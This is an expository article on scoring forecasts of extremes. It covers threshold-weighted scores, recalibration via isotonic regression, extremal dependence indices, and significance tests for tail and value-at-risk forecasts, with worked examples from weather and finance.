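The evaluator averages $S_2$ over every case in the record, so false alarms count. The extremist, who won on the restricted squared error in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, now scores worse than the perfect forecast. With the same threshold of 1.64, the expected $S_2$ is about 3.3 for the extremist and 0.016 for the perfect forecast.

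The split can also reveal differences that cancel in the overall average. Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts from two systems. System A made small errors when the outcome was below 10 and large ones when it was above 10, while System B's errors were typically the same size throughout. Their mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, were too close to show which system was better. Below 10, A was clearly better, scoring 0.61 against B's 2.65. Above 10, B was clearly better, scoring 1.36 against A's 3.53. Taggart suggests using A's forecast when both forecasts are below 10 and B's when both are above, which a user can do because the rule depends only on the forecasts.

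### Why the score still targets the mean

The squared error is a sum of smaller penalties, one for each value $\theta$ that lies between the forecast and the outcome:

$$(x-y)^2=\int_{\min(x,y)}^{\max(x,y)}2\,|y-\theta|\,d\theta .$$

Each $\theta$ can stand for a user who acts only if the forecast is above $\theta$. If the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of $\theta$, that user makes the right decision and there is no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is twice the distance from the outcome to $\theta$. The expected penalty for a forecast above $\theta$, minus that for a forecast at or below it, is

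$$2E[(\theta-Y)_+]-2E[(Y-\theta)_+]$$
$$=2(\theta-E[Y]).$$

This is negative when the mean is above $\theta$ and positive when it is below, so the best forecast is always on the same side of $\theta$ as the mean, and reporting the mean is right for every user. $S_2$ keeps the penalties for users with $\theta\ge t$ and drops the rest, which cannot give anyone a reason to report something else. Taggart derives the result from a 2016 theorem by Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger, and it also allows weights that rise gradually around the threshold.

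The upper part is consistent but not strictly consistent. If the true mean is at or below $t$, all forecasts at or below $t$ have the same expected penalty. In the neighbouring town, where the threshold is 30 °C and the true mean is 24 °C, forecasts of 10, 24 and 30 °C all have an expected $S_2$ of 0.37. A forecast of 31.8 °C, the average of the afternoons above 30 °C, has an expected $S_2$ of 25.

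This makes $S_2$ poor at separating good forecasts from bad ones when extremes are rare. The chance of passing 30 °C is 7% when the mean is 24 °C and 40% when it is 29 °C, but a forecaster who can tell these days apart gets no better score for it, because both means are below the threshold. In the simulation, the perfect forecast passes 1.64 in only about one case in 450. Its expected $S_2$ is less than 1% lower than that of a forecaster who ignores the signal and always forecasts 0, although its ordinary squared error is a third lower.

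### A miss costs $a^2$ and a false alarm $3a^2$

Now take a forecast and an outcome at equal distances $a$ on opposite sides of the threshold. The ordinary squared error is $4a^2$ whichever of the two is higher, but the upper part treats the two errors differently:

$$S_2(t-a,\,t+a)=a^2,$$
$$S_2(t+a,\,t-a)=a^2+2a\cdot a=3a^2 .$$

With a threshold of 30 °C, the upper part of the score gives a penalty of 4 when the forecast is 28 °C and the afternoon reaches 32 °C, and a penalty of 12 when the forecast is 32 °C and the afternoon reaches 28 °C. The lower part, $S_1$, gives 12 and 4, so the total penalty is 16 in both cases.

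This happens because the upper part counts the same users in both cases, those with $\theta$ between 30 and 32, and each user's penalty is twice the distance from $\theta$ to the outcome. These distances average 1 degree after the miss, when the outcome is 32, and 3 degrees after the false alarm, when the outcome is 28.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* points out this asymmetry and warns against reading it as an economic cost ratio. The factor of three does not reflect a judgement that false alarms do three times as much harm. It also applies only to mirrored errors. A forecast of 30.1 °C receives a penalty of only 0.41 if the afternoon reaches 28 °C, while any forecast at or below 30 °C receives a penalty of 25 if it reaches 35 °C. The asymmetry still matters in the dispute over AI weather models, where one side's errors are mostly misses and the other's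 are mostly false alarms.

### Quantiles and expectiles

The same construction works for other summaries. The $\alpha$-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability $\alpha$, so the median is the 50% quantile. To emphasise values above $t$, the evaluator replaces the forecast and the outcome by $x'=\max(x,t)$ and $y'=\max(y,t)$ and applies the usual quantile score:

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y'-x'), & y'\ge x',\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x'-y'), & y'<x'.\end{cases}$$

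For mirrored errors, the penalty is now $\alpha a$ for a miss and $(1-\alpha)a$ for a false alarm. The two penalties are equal for the median, but for the 90% quantile the penalty for a miss is nine times as large.

Expectiles generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The score for an $\alpha$-expectile weights squared errors from forecasts that were too low and too high in the ratio $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, so the mean is the 50% expectile. For mirrored errors, the penalties are $2\alpha a^2$ for a miss and $6(1-\alpha)a^2$ for a false alarm, which are equal for the 75% expectile. An evaluator who dislikes the factor of three could ask for that expectile, but would have to do so before the forecasts are issued. Scoring forecasts of the mean as if they were 75% expectiles would reward forecasters who were too high.

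Taggart applied the method to daily rainfall forecasts for Sydney from two systems at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, BoM and OCF. The weight rose from 0 at 35.8 mm, which Sydney exceeds on about twelve days a year, to 1 at 42.2 mm, which it exceeds on about six. BoM was better for the 90% quantile one and two days ahead, while OCF was better for the 25% quantile one day ahead. Which system is better at heavy rain therefore depends on which quantile the user needs.

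### Recalibrating the forecasts first

Forecasters are often not told which summary to report. An AI model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean, whereas a single run of a physics-based model produces one possible state of the atmosphere. If that run behaves like a random draw from the true distribution, its expected squared error is twice that of the mean, even when the physics is perfect. In the neighbouring town, the run's expected squared error would be 32 instead of 16. Taggart's score is also consistent for the mean, so it arguably favours the AI model too.

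To get round this, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) proposed the potential CRPS in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. The evaluator turns each model's numbers into probability forecasts, using the same statistical method for every model, and then averages the CRPS of those forecasts.

The method, isotonic distributional regression, assumes only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower chance of the outcome exceeding any threshold. Within that constraint, it finds the probabilities that best fit the outcomes.

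| Forecast | Outcome | Passed 30 °C? | Fitted chance of passing 30 °C | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 25 °C | No | 0% | 25 °C for certain |
| 24 °C | 31 °C | Yes | 50% | 29 or 31 °C, equally likely |
| 26 °C | 29 °C | No | 50% | 29 or 31 °C, equally likely |
| 28 °C | 33 °C | Yes | 100% | 33 °C for certain |

The second and third days break the rule, because the lower forecast preceded the hotter afternoon. The method pools them and gives both the average, 50%. Repeating this at every threshold produces the distributions in the last column. The CRPS is 0 on the first and last days and 0.5 °C on each of the two pooled days, so the mean, which is the potential CRPS, is 0.25 °C. Someone who gave the distribution of all four outcomes every day would get 1.625 °C, the highest potential CRPS possible with these outcomes.

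*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to extremes by scoring the fitted distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. With a threshold of 30 °C, each pooled day scores 0.25 °C and the average is 0.125 °C. The same distributions also minimise the weighted score, so no separate fit is needed. If the threshold varies from case to case, as monthly records do, the evaluator first subtracts it from both forecast and outcome.

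### What recalibration forgives

All four forecasts in the example are too low, by 4.5 °C on average, and none reaches 30 °C. Adding 5 °C to each would cut the mean absolute error from 4.5 to 1.5 °C but leave the potential CRPS unchanged, because that score uses only the order of the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated cases and four forecasts based on the same information. The root mean squared errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, while the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

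The measure therefore assesses how much information a forecast contains and ignores miscalibration. That suits a forecaster who uses the model as guidance. If afternoons above 30 °C have often followed a forecast of 28 °C, the forecaster can issue a heat warning when the model forecasts 28 °C. The measure is unsuitable for someone who takes a forecast of 28 °C on a phone at face value. Gneiting and colleagues call it a measure of potential ability, and still prefer in principle to specify the score in advance when possible.

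Recalibration also can't remove random variation. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast of the mean has a potential CRPS of 0.46 with unlimited data. A single random draw from the perfect distribution has 0.53, close to the 0.56 of a forecast that uses no information about the individual case. The draw's noise hides most of the signal, so a single physics-based run that resembles such a draw would remain at a disadvantage after recalibration.

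Another limitation comes from fitting the probabilities to the same outcomes that the evaluator then scores. Gneiting and colleagues recommend hundreds to a few thousand cases, and used about 730 at each location. But few of those cases are extreme. If only one of $n$ outcomes passes the threshold, and the forecast for that case was the $k$-th highest, the threshold-weighted potential CRPS is

$$\frac{y-t}{n}\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr).$$

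The result depends on the rank of one forecast. First place gives a perfect score, second place gives half the maximum penalty, and tenth place gives nine tenths of the maximum.

If no outcome passes the threshold, the fitted chance of an extreme is always zero, so every model gets a perfect score, even one that forecast a record every day. In the data that Biegert and colleagues used, only 34% of locations had a record-high monthly temperature during the test year. The other 66% don't affect a comparison on those records, no matter how many false alarms the models produced there.

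A forecaster also may not be able to achieve the potential in real time with this method. When fitted to past data, it gives probability only to values that have already occurred, so it rules out new records. Biegert and colleagues note that the score for a record depends only on how far the outcome beat the old record, so it is identical for all models.

### Scoring warnings as yes or no

Weather services often reduce a forecast to whether it passes a warning threshold. Each case is then a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct "no". Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an example with 1,000 cases: 55 hits, 45 misses, 45 false alarms and 855 correct "no" forecasts. The usual summaries are

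$$H=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}=0.55,$$
$$F=\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct no}}=0.05 .$$

$H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The hit rate alone has the same flaw as a restricted score, since it uses only cases in which the event happened, and a forecaster who always warns gets a perfect hit rate. The threat score, also called the critical success index, accounts for false alarms by dividing the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives 0.38 here. Higher is better for all these measures except $F$.

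Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, identifies two problems with rare events. There are few of them, so every measure is noisy, and most measures also tend towards a trivial value as events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson show the second problem with 6,266 rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the threshold, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero, and the odds ratio, which compares correct forecasts with wrong ones, rose towards infinity. Proper scores can also be misleading for rare events. In *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, Ferro (2017) shows that a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which approaches the perfect score of zero as the event becomes rarer, even though the forecaster has no skill.

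The extremal dependence index (EDI) compares how fast the two rates shrink:

$$\mathrm{EDI}=\frac{\ln F-\ln H}{\ln F+\ln H}.$$

This measure is 0 for random warnings, approaches 1 for very good ones, and is 0.67 in the example. The table shows an invented forecaster who issues as many warnings as there are events and whose hit rate is the square root of the event's frequency. The Peirce skill score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, $H-F$.

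| Frequency of the event | Hit rate | Threat score | Peirce skill score | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

As the event becomes rarer, the EDI approaches one third, while the other measures approach zero. With random warnings, the hit rate would fall in proportion to the event's frequency. This forecaster's hit rate falls more slowly, and the EDI measures that advantage.

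*Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) prefers the Peirce skill score for rare events because, unlike the threat score, it does not depend explicitly on how common the event is. This base-rate independence is useful when the event's frequency changes from year to year but the forecaster's skill does not. It doesn't stop a measure from degenerating, though, as the table shows. Ferro and Stephenson make the same point about the hit rate, which is independent of the base rate but still falls to zero.

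They also proposed a symmetric version (SEDI), which includes $1-H$ and $1-F$ and is 0.71 in the example. Researchers still use both indices. *PARDIG* (2026) reports SEDI for satellite-based rainfall estimates up to 25 mm an hour. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, found that the EDI also gave consistent results for frequent wind events.

A forecaster can't easily exploit these indices by warning more often. If the forecaster in the example also warned on a random tenth of the days without a warning, the hit rate would rise from 0.55 to 0.60, but the EDI would fall from 0.67 to 0.58. Ferro and Stephenson call the new indices "harder to hedge", which is a weaker property than consistency. They also note that a yes/no forecast can't fully express what an uncertain forecaster believes. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a flood can't honestly answer yes or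 no until the user explains when a warning is worthwhile.

The extremal indices may also need recalibration. For an earlier index of this type, Ferro and Stephenson advise adjusting the forecast threshold until there are as many warnings as events, because otherwise the limit for rare events may have no clear meaning. The adjustment hides over-warning and under-warning, so they suggest also reporting the frequency bias, which is the number of warnings divided by the number of events.

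### Tail properties that no score can target

An evaluator might prefer to ask directly about the tail, for instance for the highest possible temperature. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no scoring function is strictly consistent for this number. The same is true of the extreme value index, which describes how heavy a distribution's tail is, and of similar measures.

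These properties all behave in the same way when two distributions are mixed. Suppose the highest possible temperature is 35 °C under distribution $F_0$ and 45 °C under $F_1$. If the weather follows $F_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $F_0$ otherwise, the highest possible temperature is 35 °C when $\lambda = 0$ but 45 °C for every $\lambda$ above zero.

An expected score can't jump like that, because under the mixture it is the weighted average of the expected scores under $F_0$ and $F_1$. If a strictly consistent score existed, the answer 35 would have to win under $F_0$ and 45 under $F_1$. Say that 35 wins by 1 point under $F_0$ and 45 wins by 3 points under $F_1$. Under the mixture, the expected lead of 45 over 35 is

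$$3\lambda-(1-\lambda)=4\lambda-1 .$$

The two answers tie at $\lambda=1/4$, although 45 is the only correct one there. At $\lambda=1/10$, the wrong answer scores better. Other leads would move the tie to a different $\lambda$ but couldn't remove it, so no such score exists.

Asking for more numbers sometimes solves this kind of problem. For example, no score is strictly consistent for the variance alone, but an evaluator can ask for the mean and the mean square and compute the variance from them. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved summaries lets an evaluator obtain these tail properties in the same way. Asking for the whole distribution doesn't help either, as the earlier example of the fat-tailed mixture showed.

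The theorem does not rule out scores for high quantiles. A dam builder who can't get a testable forecast of the largest possible flood can instead ask for the level that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that people often need such quantities anyway and mainly use the extreme value index to estimate them.

### What if a miss is worse than a false alarm?

A flood without a warning can kill people, while an unnecessary warning may only waste an afternoon. An evaluator who therefore thinks false alarms hardly matter can give them a small weight in the score, rather than ignore them by scoring only the observed extremes.

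Suppose protecting a town against heat costs 1 unit and a hot afternoon without protection costs 10. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm wastes 1 unit and a miss wastes 9. Protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of heat is above 10%, that is, whenever the 90% quantile of the temperature is above the threshold. In the neighbouring town, half the days have a 7% chance of passing 30 °C and the other half a 31% chance. The table gives the expected waste per day.

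| Policy | Both errors priced | False alarms ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if the chance is above 10% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Always warn | 0.81 | 0 |
| Never warn | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Even if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, warning every day is worse than warning selectively. Daily warnings become the best policy for these days only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad. Ignoring false alarms amounts to making that ratio infinite, which would justify a warning even in midwinter. Few users could want that, and people who hear a warning every day may stop listening.

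The quantile score suits a user like this because it penalizes misses and false alarms in the ratio of $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. For a ratio of 9 to 1, the evaluator asks for the 90% quantile. Taggart's squared-error split can't apply such a ratio to forecasts of the mean. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* acknowledges that the split may not reflect the preferences of users for whom misses are worse than false alarms, and leaves open whether any suitable measure exists for single-number forecasts.

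The difficulty is greatest for forecasts that already exist, since nobody asked their developers for a 90% quantile. Gneiting and colleagues suggest a variant of their method that could help, in which the evaluator recalibrates each model's numbers to the required quantile and then applies the quantile score to all cases. This accounts for the user's costs and counts false alarms that remain after recalibration, but it doesn't penalize a model whose published numbers are consistently too low. If people will act on those published numbers, the evaluator should apply the user's costs to the warnings as issued.

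## Do weighted scores find the better forecast in samples of realistic size?

Weighted scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score are proper, so with unlimited data they never rank a wrong forecast above the true distribution. But a real test period contains few extremes, and statisticians disagree about whether a significance test on so little data is better at finding the better forecast when it uses a weighted score instead of an ordinary one.

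### Five observations in the tail

In *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, Diks and colleagues tested their proper scores on the two distributions that had exposed the flaw in the earlier weighted score, the standard normal and the fatter-tailed Student $t$. The data were again normal, and the scores emphasised outcomes below a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, they lengthened the sample to keep an average of five observations below it. This required about 100 observations for a threshold of −1.64, about 800 for −2.5 and about 3,700 for −3.

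In these results, the power of the tests, meaning their chance of detecting a real difference, rises as the threshold falls and becomes more extreme. The rise comes from the longer samples used at lower thresholds, not from the weights. Lerch and colleagues showed this by repeating the experiment and also running Diebold–Mariano tests on the unweighted CRPS and logarithmic score, using the same samples. The unweighted logarithmic score did about as well as the weighted scores, and in a one-sided version of the test it had much higher power than any of them at low thresholds.

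Diks and colleagues had already found some evidence of this in their 2008 working paper, where they kept the sample size fixed. When they set the threshold so high that the weighted scores covered nearly the whole distribution, the tests identified the true distribution in about 80% of samples of 500 and in almost all samples of 2,000.

### Why the ordinary logarithmic score is hard to beat

Lerch and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose the data come from one of two known distributions, with densities $f_0$ and $f_1$. Among all tests that wrongly reject $f_0$ at most 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio test has the best chance of rejecting it when $f_1$ is true. This test rejects $f_0$ when

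$$\sum_{t=1}^n\bigl[\log f_1(y_t)-\log f_0(y_t)\bigr]>\log k,$$

where $k$ is chosen to give the 5% error rate. The left-hand side is the total difference between the logarithmic scores of the two forecasts. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test on the logarithmic score uses the same sum, but compares it with a critical value estimated from the data. It therefore comes close to the best power that any test can have.

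A test on another score can exceed that maximum only by rejecting true hypotheses too often. In the simulations, tests on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the conditional likelihood score exceeded it for thresholds between 0 and 1, and they rejected true hypotheses more than 5% of the time.

A weighted score loses power because it ignores information. Suppose the outcomes follow $N(0,1)$, and we compare this correct forecast with a rival forecast of $N(0.2,1)$. With the ordinary logarithmic score, a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test needs about 785 cases to have an 80% chance of finding the correct forecast significantly better. With the censored likelihood score for outcomes above 1.64, it needs about 2,800. The exact values of the other 95% of outcomes are also evidence that the rival forecast is too high, but the censored score uses only the fact that they were below the threshold.

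### When both forecasts are wrong

The theorem assumes that one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, which is rarely true in practice. Lerch and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment, with 100 observations per sample and three distributions that differ only above zero. The first is the standard normal. The second is heavy-tailed and follows a Student $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom above zero, so very high values are much more common than under the normal. The third is an equal mixture of the other two.

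They first drew normal data and compared the mixture with the heavy-tailed forecast, then drew heavy-tailed data and compared it with the normal forecast. The mixture is the better forecast both times because half of it is the true distribution. Under any proper score, the expected score of a mixture of the truth and a wrong forecast is at least as good as that of the wrong forecast alone.

With normal data, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured the mixture forecast more often as the threshold rose. With heavy-tailed data, they favoured it less often as the threshold rose, until they almost never did. At high thresholds, they increasingly favoured the normal forecast, even though it was worse.

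This happens because many samples contain no outcome above the threshold. For an outcome below the threshold $t$, the censored likelihood penalty is $-\log F(t)$, which is smallest for the forecast that gives the least probability to extremes. In a sample with no exceedance, the forecast with the lighter tail therefore scores better in every case, whatever the true distribution is. With a threshold of 5, the heavy-tailed distribution produces an exceedance about once in 270 cases, so 69% of samples of 100 contain none. In those samples the normal forecast leads by the same tiny amount in every case, so the score differences have no variance and the lead is infinitely many standard errors from zero.

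The heavier-tailed forecast needs much more evidence to win. Suppose the score difference is close to zero except on $m$ of the $n$ cases, where it has some large value $D$. If $m$ is small compared with $n$, the test statistic is about

$$\sqrt n\;\frac{mD/n}{D\sqrt{m/n}}=\sqrt m .$$

The size of $D$ cancels out of the statistic, so one exceedance gives a value of about 1 however badly the lighter-tailed forecast fails on it. Four exceedances are needed to pass 1.96. With a threshold of 5, a sample of 100 contains 0.37 exceedances on average, so it will almost never contain four.

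Lerch and colleagues suspect that the good results with normal data had the same cause, since the mixture has a lighter tail than the competing forecast in that case. The conditional likelihood score avoids these wrong conclusions only because both forecasts score zero when there are no exceedances, so the test favors neither.

### The case for ignoring the rest of the distribution

Holzmann and Klar replied that such experiments don't test weighted scores for their purpose, which is to ignore how forecasts perform outside the region the evaluator cares about. In the second experiment by Lerch and colleagues, every forecast was correct for negative outcomes, so there were no errors outside the region of interest to ignore. In the comparison of the normal and Student $t$ distributions, the errors are the same in both tails, so focusing on one tail gains nothing.

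They also argue that such an evaluator is testing a different hypothesis. Let $A$ be the region of interest, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two forecast densities. The evaluator wants to know whether the true density $p$ agrees with $p_0$ or with $p_1$ inside $A$:

$$H_0:\;p=p_0\text{ on }A,\qquad H_1:\;p=p_1\text{ on }A .$$

Neither hypothesis specifies the shape of $p$ outside $A$, so each allows many distributions and the Neyman–Pearson theorem does not apply directly. A test based on an ordinary score would need a critical value that is valid for every possible shape outside $A$, which is generally impractical.

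Merging all outcomes outside $A$ into one solves this. Each hypothesis then allows only one distribution for the merged outcomes, and the likelihood ratio between the two is the difference in censored likelihood scores. Holzmann and Klar proved that the test based on this difference is the most powerful one-sided test among those based on localising scores, which depend only on the forecast inside $A$. Among all tests with the same error rate, it has the highest minimum power across all shapes outside $A$. They could not establish whether, with more than one observation, it is also the most powerful of all tests for every such shape.

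Weighted scores helped in one simulation with normally distributed data. One forecast had too heavy a lower tail, and the other had an upper tail that was too heavy by the same amount. The two were equally good overall, so ordinary scores rarely separated them. Weighted scores that emphasised positive outcomes favoured the forecast with the correct upper half, which is what an evaluator interested in high values would want.

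These simulations don't fully answer Lerch and colleagues, though. The data were always normal, so the better forecast in the upper tail was always the one with the lighter tail. That forecast would also win in samples without exceedances, whether or not it was better. Holzmann and Klar tried the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the score differences, and in one scenario it had much higher power than the Diebold–Mariano test. But ranking discards most of the information about how large a rare penalty is, so this test probably makes it even easier for the forecast with the lighter tail to win.

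Their example with real data is more persuasive because it does not depend on a few extreme values. They compared 1,525 daily forecasts of Deutsche Bank's share returns from two models, one with symmetric Student $t$ shocks and one with skewed ones. Over all days, the test statistic for the logarithmic score was only 0.39 in favour of the symmetric model. The censored likelihood score for falls of more than 1%, which occurred on 30% of days, favoured the skewed model with a statistic of 2.38. For positive returns, it favoured the symmetric model with 1.93, just short of significance, so the two models' advantages had cancelled out in the overall score. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the threshold-weighted CRPS for the same falls gave a statistic of only 1.38.

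The two sides are answering different questions. The ordinary logarithmic score is better for finding out which of two forecasts is the true distribution, because it uses every observation fully. If both forecasts are wrong over different ranges of outcomes and the user depends on only one of those ranges, a weighted score is the right choice, provided enough outcomes fall in that range.

### The number of exceedances is the sample size

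In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) shows how many outcomes are needed to identify the better forecast when the forecasts are extreme quantiles or prediction intervals with a high chance of containing the outcome. Electricity companies and epidemic forecasters use such intervals, and banks' capital requirements depend on extreme quantiles of their losses.

The usual score for an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome with probability $\alpha$ is

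$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from }y\text{ to the interval}).$$

The distance is zero if the outcome $y$ lies inside the interval. The score penalizes width every day and adds a large penalty when the outcome falls outside. For a 99% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and each unit of distance adds 200 to the penalty.

If an outcome falls inside both of two rival intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in width, which the evaluator already knew. Only an exceedance, an outcome outside at least one of the intervals, adds information. A comparison of 99% intervals over 10,000 days therefore depends on little more than 100 of those days. Comparisons of extreme quantiles also depend on exceedances. A calibrated forecast of the loss that a bank should exceed on 2.5% of days gives about six exceedances in 250 trading days.

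Coelho proved that the number of exceedances needed to separate two forecasts does not depend on how extreme the level is, but the number of cases needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of an exceedance. For some pairs of forecasts, no test can do better. In one simulation, he compared the exact interval with one that was too narrow, at levels from 80% to 99.5%. A method that checked after every case detected the difference after a median of 191 to 237 exceedances across these levels. Collecting those exceedances took roughly 40 times as many cases at 99.5% as at 80%.

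### How the less cautious forecast wins

When exceedances are few, the Diebold–Mariano test also tends to favour the less cautious forecast. In one of Coelho's simulations, the outcomes follow $N(0,1)$ and two forecasters issue 99% intervals. One interval, ±2.19, is 15% too narrow. The other, about ±3.15, is too wide and was chosen to have the same expected score. On a day without an exceedance, the narrow interval scores 1.93 better. On the 2.9% of days when the outcome falls outside it, it incurs an extra penalty averaging about 67, which offsets this advantage in the long run.

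The table shows results for 250 days if every exceedance adds the same penalty. The score difference is the narrow interval's score minus the wide one's, so a negative value means the narrow interval scored better.

| Exceedances in 250 days | Mean score difference | Standard deviation | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.12 | 7.4 | −2.4 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 11.1 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 1.04 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
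| 15 | 2.12 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

About seven exceedances are expected. With four fewer, the narrow interval is significantly better. With four more, the mean difference shifts just as far in the other direction, but the result is not significant. Exceedances raise both the mean difference and its estimated standard deviation, so a sample with few of them favours the narrow interval and also makes the estimated difference look more precise than it is. The wide interval needs 15 exceedances, about twice the expected number, to be significantly better.

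With these equal penalties, the narrow interval would score significantly better in about 7% of samples and the wide one in under 1%. A 5% test should give 2.5% in each direction. In Coelho's simulation, the figures were 12.0% and 0.3%. Real exceedances vary in severity, and a sample with only mild ones also favours the narrow interval. When the outcomes had heavy tails and changing volatility, the narrow interval scored significantly better in 18.6% of samples and the wide one in none.

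The error depended mainly on the expected number of exceedances of the narrower interval. Whenever that number was below 25, the narrow interval won more than 5% of the time, at least twice the nominal rate. With heavy tails, this sometimes happened even with 63 expected exceedances.

In this failure, unlike the forecaster's dilemma, the evaluator scores every case with a proper score, but too few of the cases are informative. More data would solve this problem, whereas with outcome-selected cases it makes the wrong verdict more certain. Having too few extremes also rewards forecasters who understate them, rather than those who exaggerate them, as selecting extremes does.

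Although only exceedances are informative, scoring them alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, this time by favoring the needlessly wide interval.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Banks forecast value-at-risk together with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed value-at-risk. Coelho compared six common models for forecasting both on seven stock indices, including the S&P 500, the DAX and the Nikkei 225, using prices from January 2000 to September 2026. He tested each pair of models in separate windows of 250 days, the length of a regulatory test period. For each significant result, he checked whether the winner also had the better average score on all the other days.

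| | 97.5% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| Median exceedances per window | 9 | 4 |
| Tests with a significant result | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Significant results for the less cautious model | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Of these, contradicted by the other days | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| Significant results for the more cautious model, contradicted by the other days | 6.9% | 10.5% |

At the 97.5% level, the other days contradicted about 51 of 277 results for the less cautious model and 7 of 102 for the more cautious one. The tests overlap heavily because the same market falls affect many indices and pairs of models. Coelho allows for this overlap and gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points for the difference between the two contradiction rates. At the 99% level, the interval starts at zero.

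The large share of wins for the less cautious model is weaker evidence of a fault in the test, because less cautious models may really have been better. Over the full period, they won 67% of the significant comparisons at the 97.5% level, not far below the 73% in the windows. At the 99% level, they won only 51% over the full period, compared with 80% in the windows, so much of their advantage at that level seems to come from the short windows.

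Expected shortfall has a further difficulty that more data cannot remove. Suppose the model that forecasts the lower expected shortfall has scored better on every day so far. A one-in-a-million loss could still be large enough to reverse the ranking, and the record would probably not include one. Coelho proved that without an assumption about how large losses can be, no test that controls its error rate can reliably show that the lower forecast is better. A test can show that it is worse, because even larger losses would only put it further behind.

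### Can a test catch a bank that understates its risk?

*Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) had already reported wrong-direction results of this kind in simulations. The returns followed a Student $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. One forecaster knew this, while the other assumed a normal distribution and so understated the risk. For a $1 million portfolio, the correct 1% value-at-risk was $26,147 and the normal forecast was $22,995. For risk forecasts at the 1% level, the table shows how often a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% significance level found each forecaster significantly better.

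| Days | Value-at-risk: correct forecast wins | Value-at-risk: normal forecast wins | With expected shortfall: correct forecast wins | With expected shortfall: normal forecast wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 2,500 | 15.2% | 0.3% | 36.1% | 0.1% |

With one or two years of data, a significant result is more likely to favour the wrong forecast than the right one. Even with ten years of data, the comparison identifies the better value-at-risk forecast in only about one record in seven. Adding expected shortfall helps in long records because it also measures how severe the losses are. When Bauer let volatility change over time, as it does in real markets, the forecast that assumed a normal distribution won 10.1% of the one-year comparisons on value-at-risk and the correct one won 0.5%.

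With one year of data, the test also detects overstated risk more often than understated risk. Suppose a bank has to report the loss that it will exceed on 1% of days. If it instead reports the smaller loss that it will exceed on 2% of days, the test finds the correct forecast better only 2.5% of the time. If it reports the larger loss that it will exceed on 0.5% of days, the test finds the correct forecast better 14.4% of the time. With ten years of data, the test detects each error about half the time.

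Bauer also examined the model confidence set, a procedure that removes significantly inferior models one at a time until it finds no more significant differences. With very heavy-tailed returns and one year of data, it removed the true model in 22% of simulations of 1% value-at-risk. It removed an otherwise identical model with normal shocks in only 2%, even though that model had a larger expected penalty. With four years of data, it was still more likely to remove the true model than the one with normal shocks.

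### What helps

The simplest precaution is to report the number of exceedances, counted from the forecasts and outcomes, alongside the test result. If there are only a few, a significant result for the less cautious forecast deserves little trust.

The standard corrections for small samples are not enough. Coelho tried two, and neither changed the narrow interval's win rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. These corrections adjust for uncertainty in the variance estimate, but the main problem is that the score differences are skewed, with many small gains and a few large losses.

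A bootstrap-$t$ test allows for the skewness. The evaluator draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed score differences and calculates the test statistic for each. The critical values come from the distribution of these statistics instead of the normal distribution. If the differences are correlated over time, the evaluator resamples blocks of consecutive days. With the bootstrap-$t$ test, the narrow interval's rate of significant wins in Coelho's simulations was at most 3.6%, except in one setting with four expected exceedances, where it was 6.4%.

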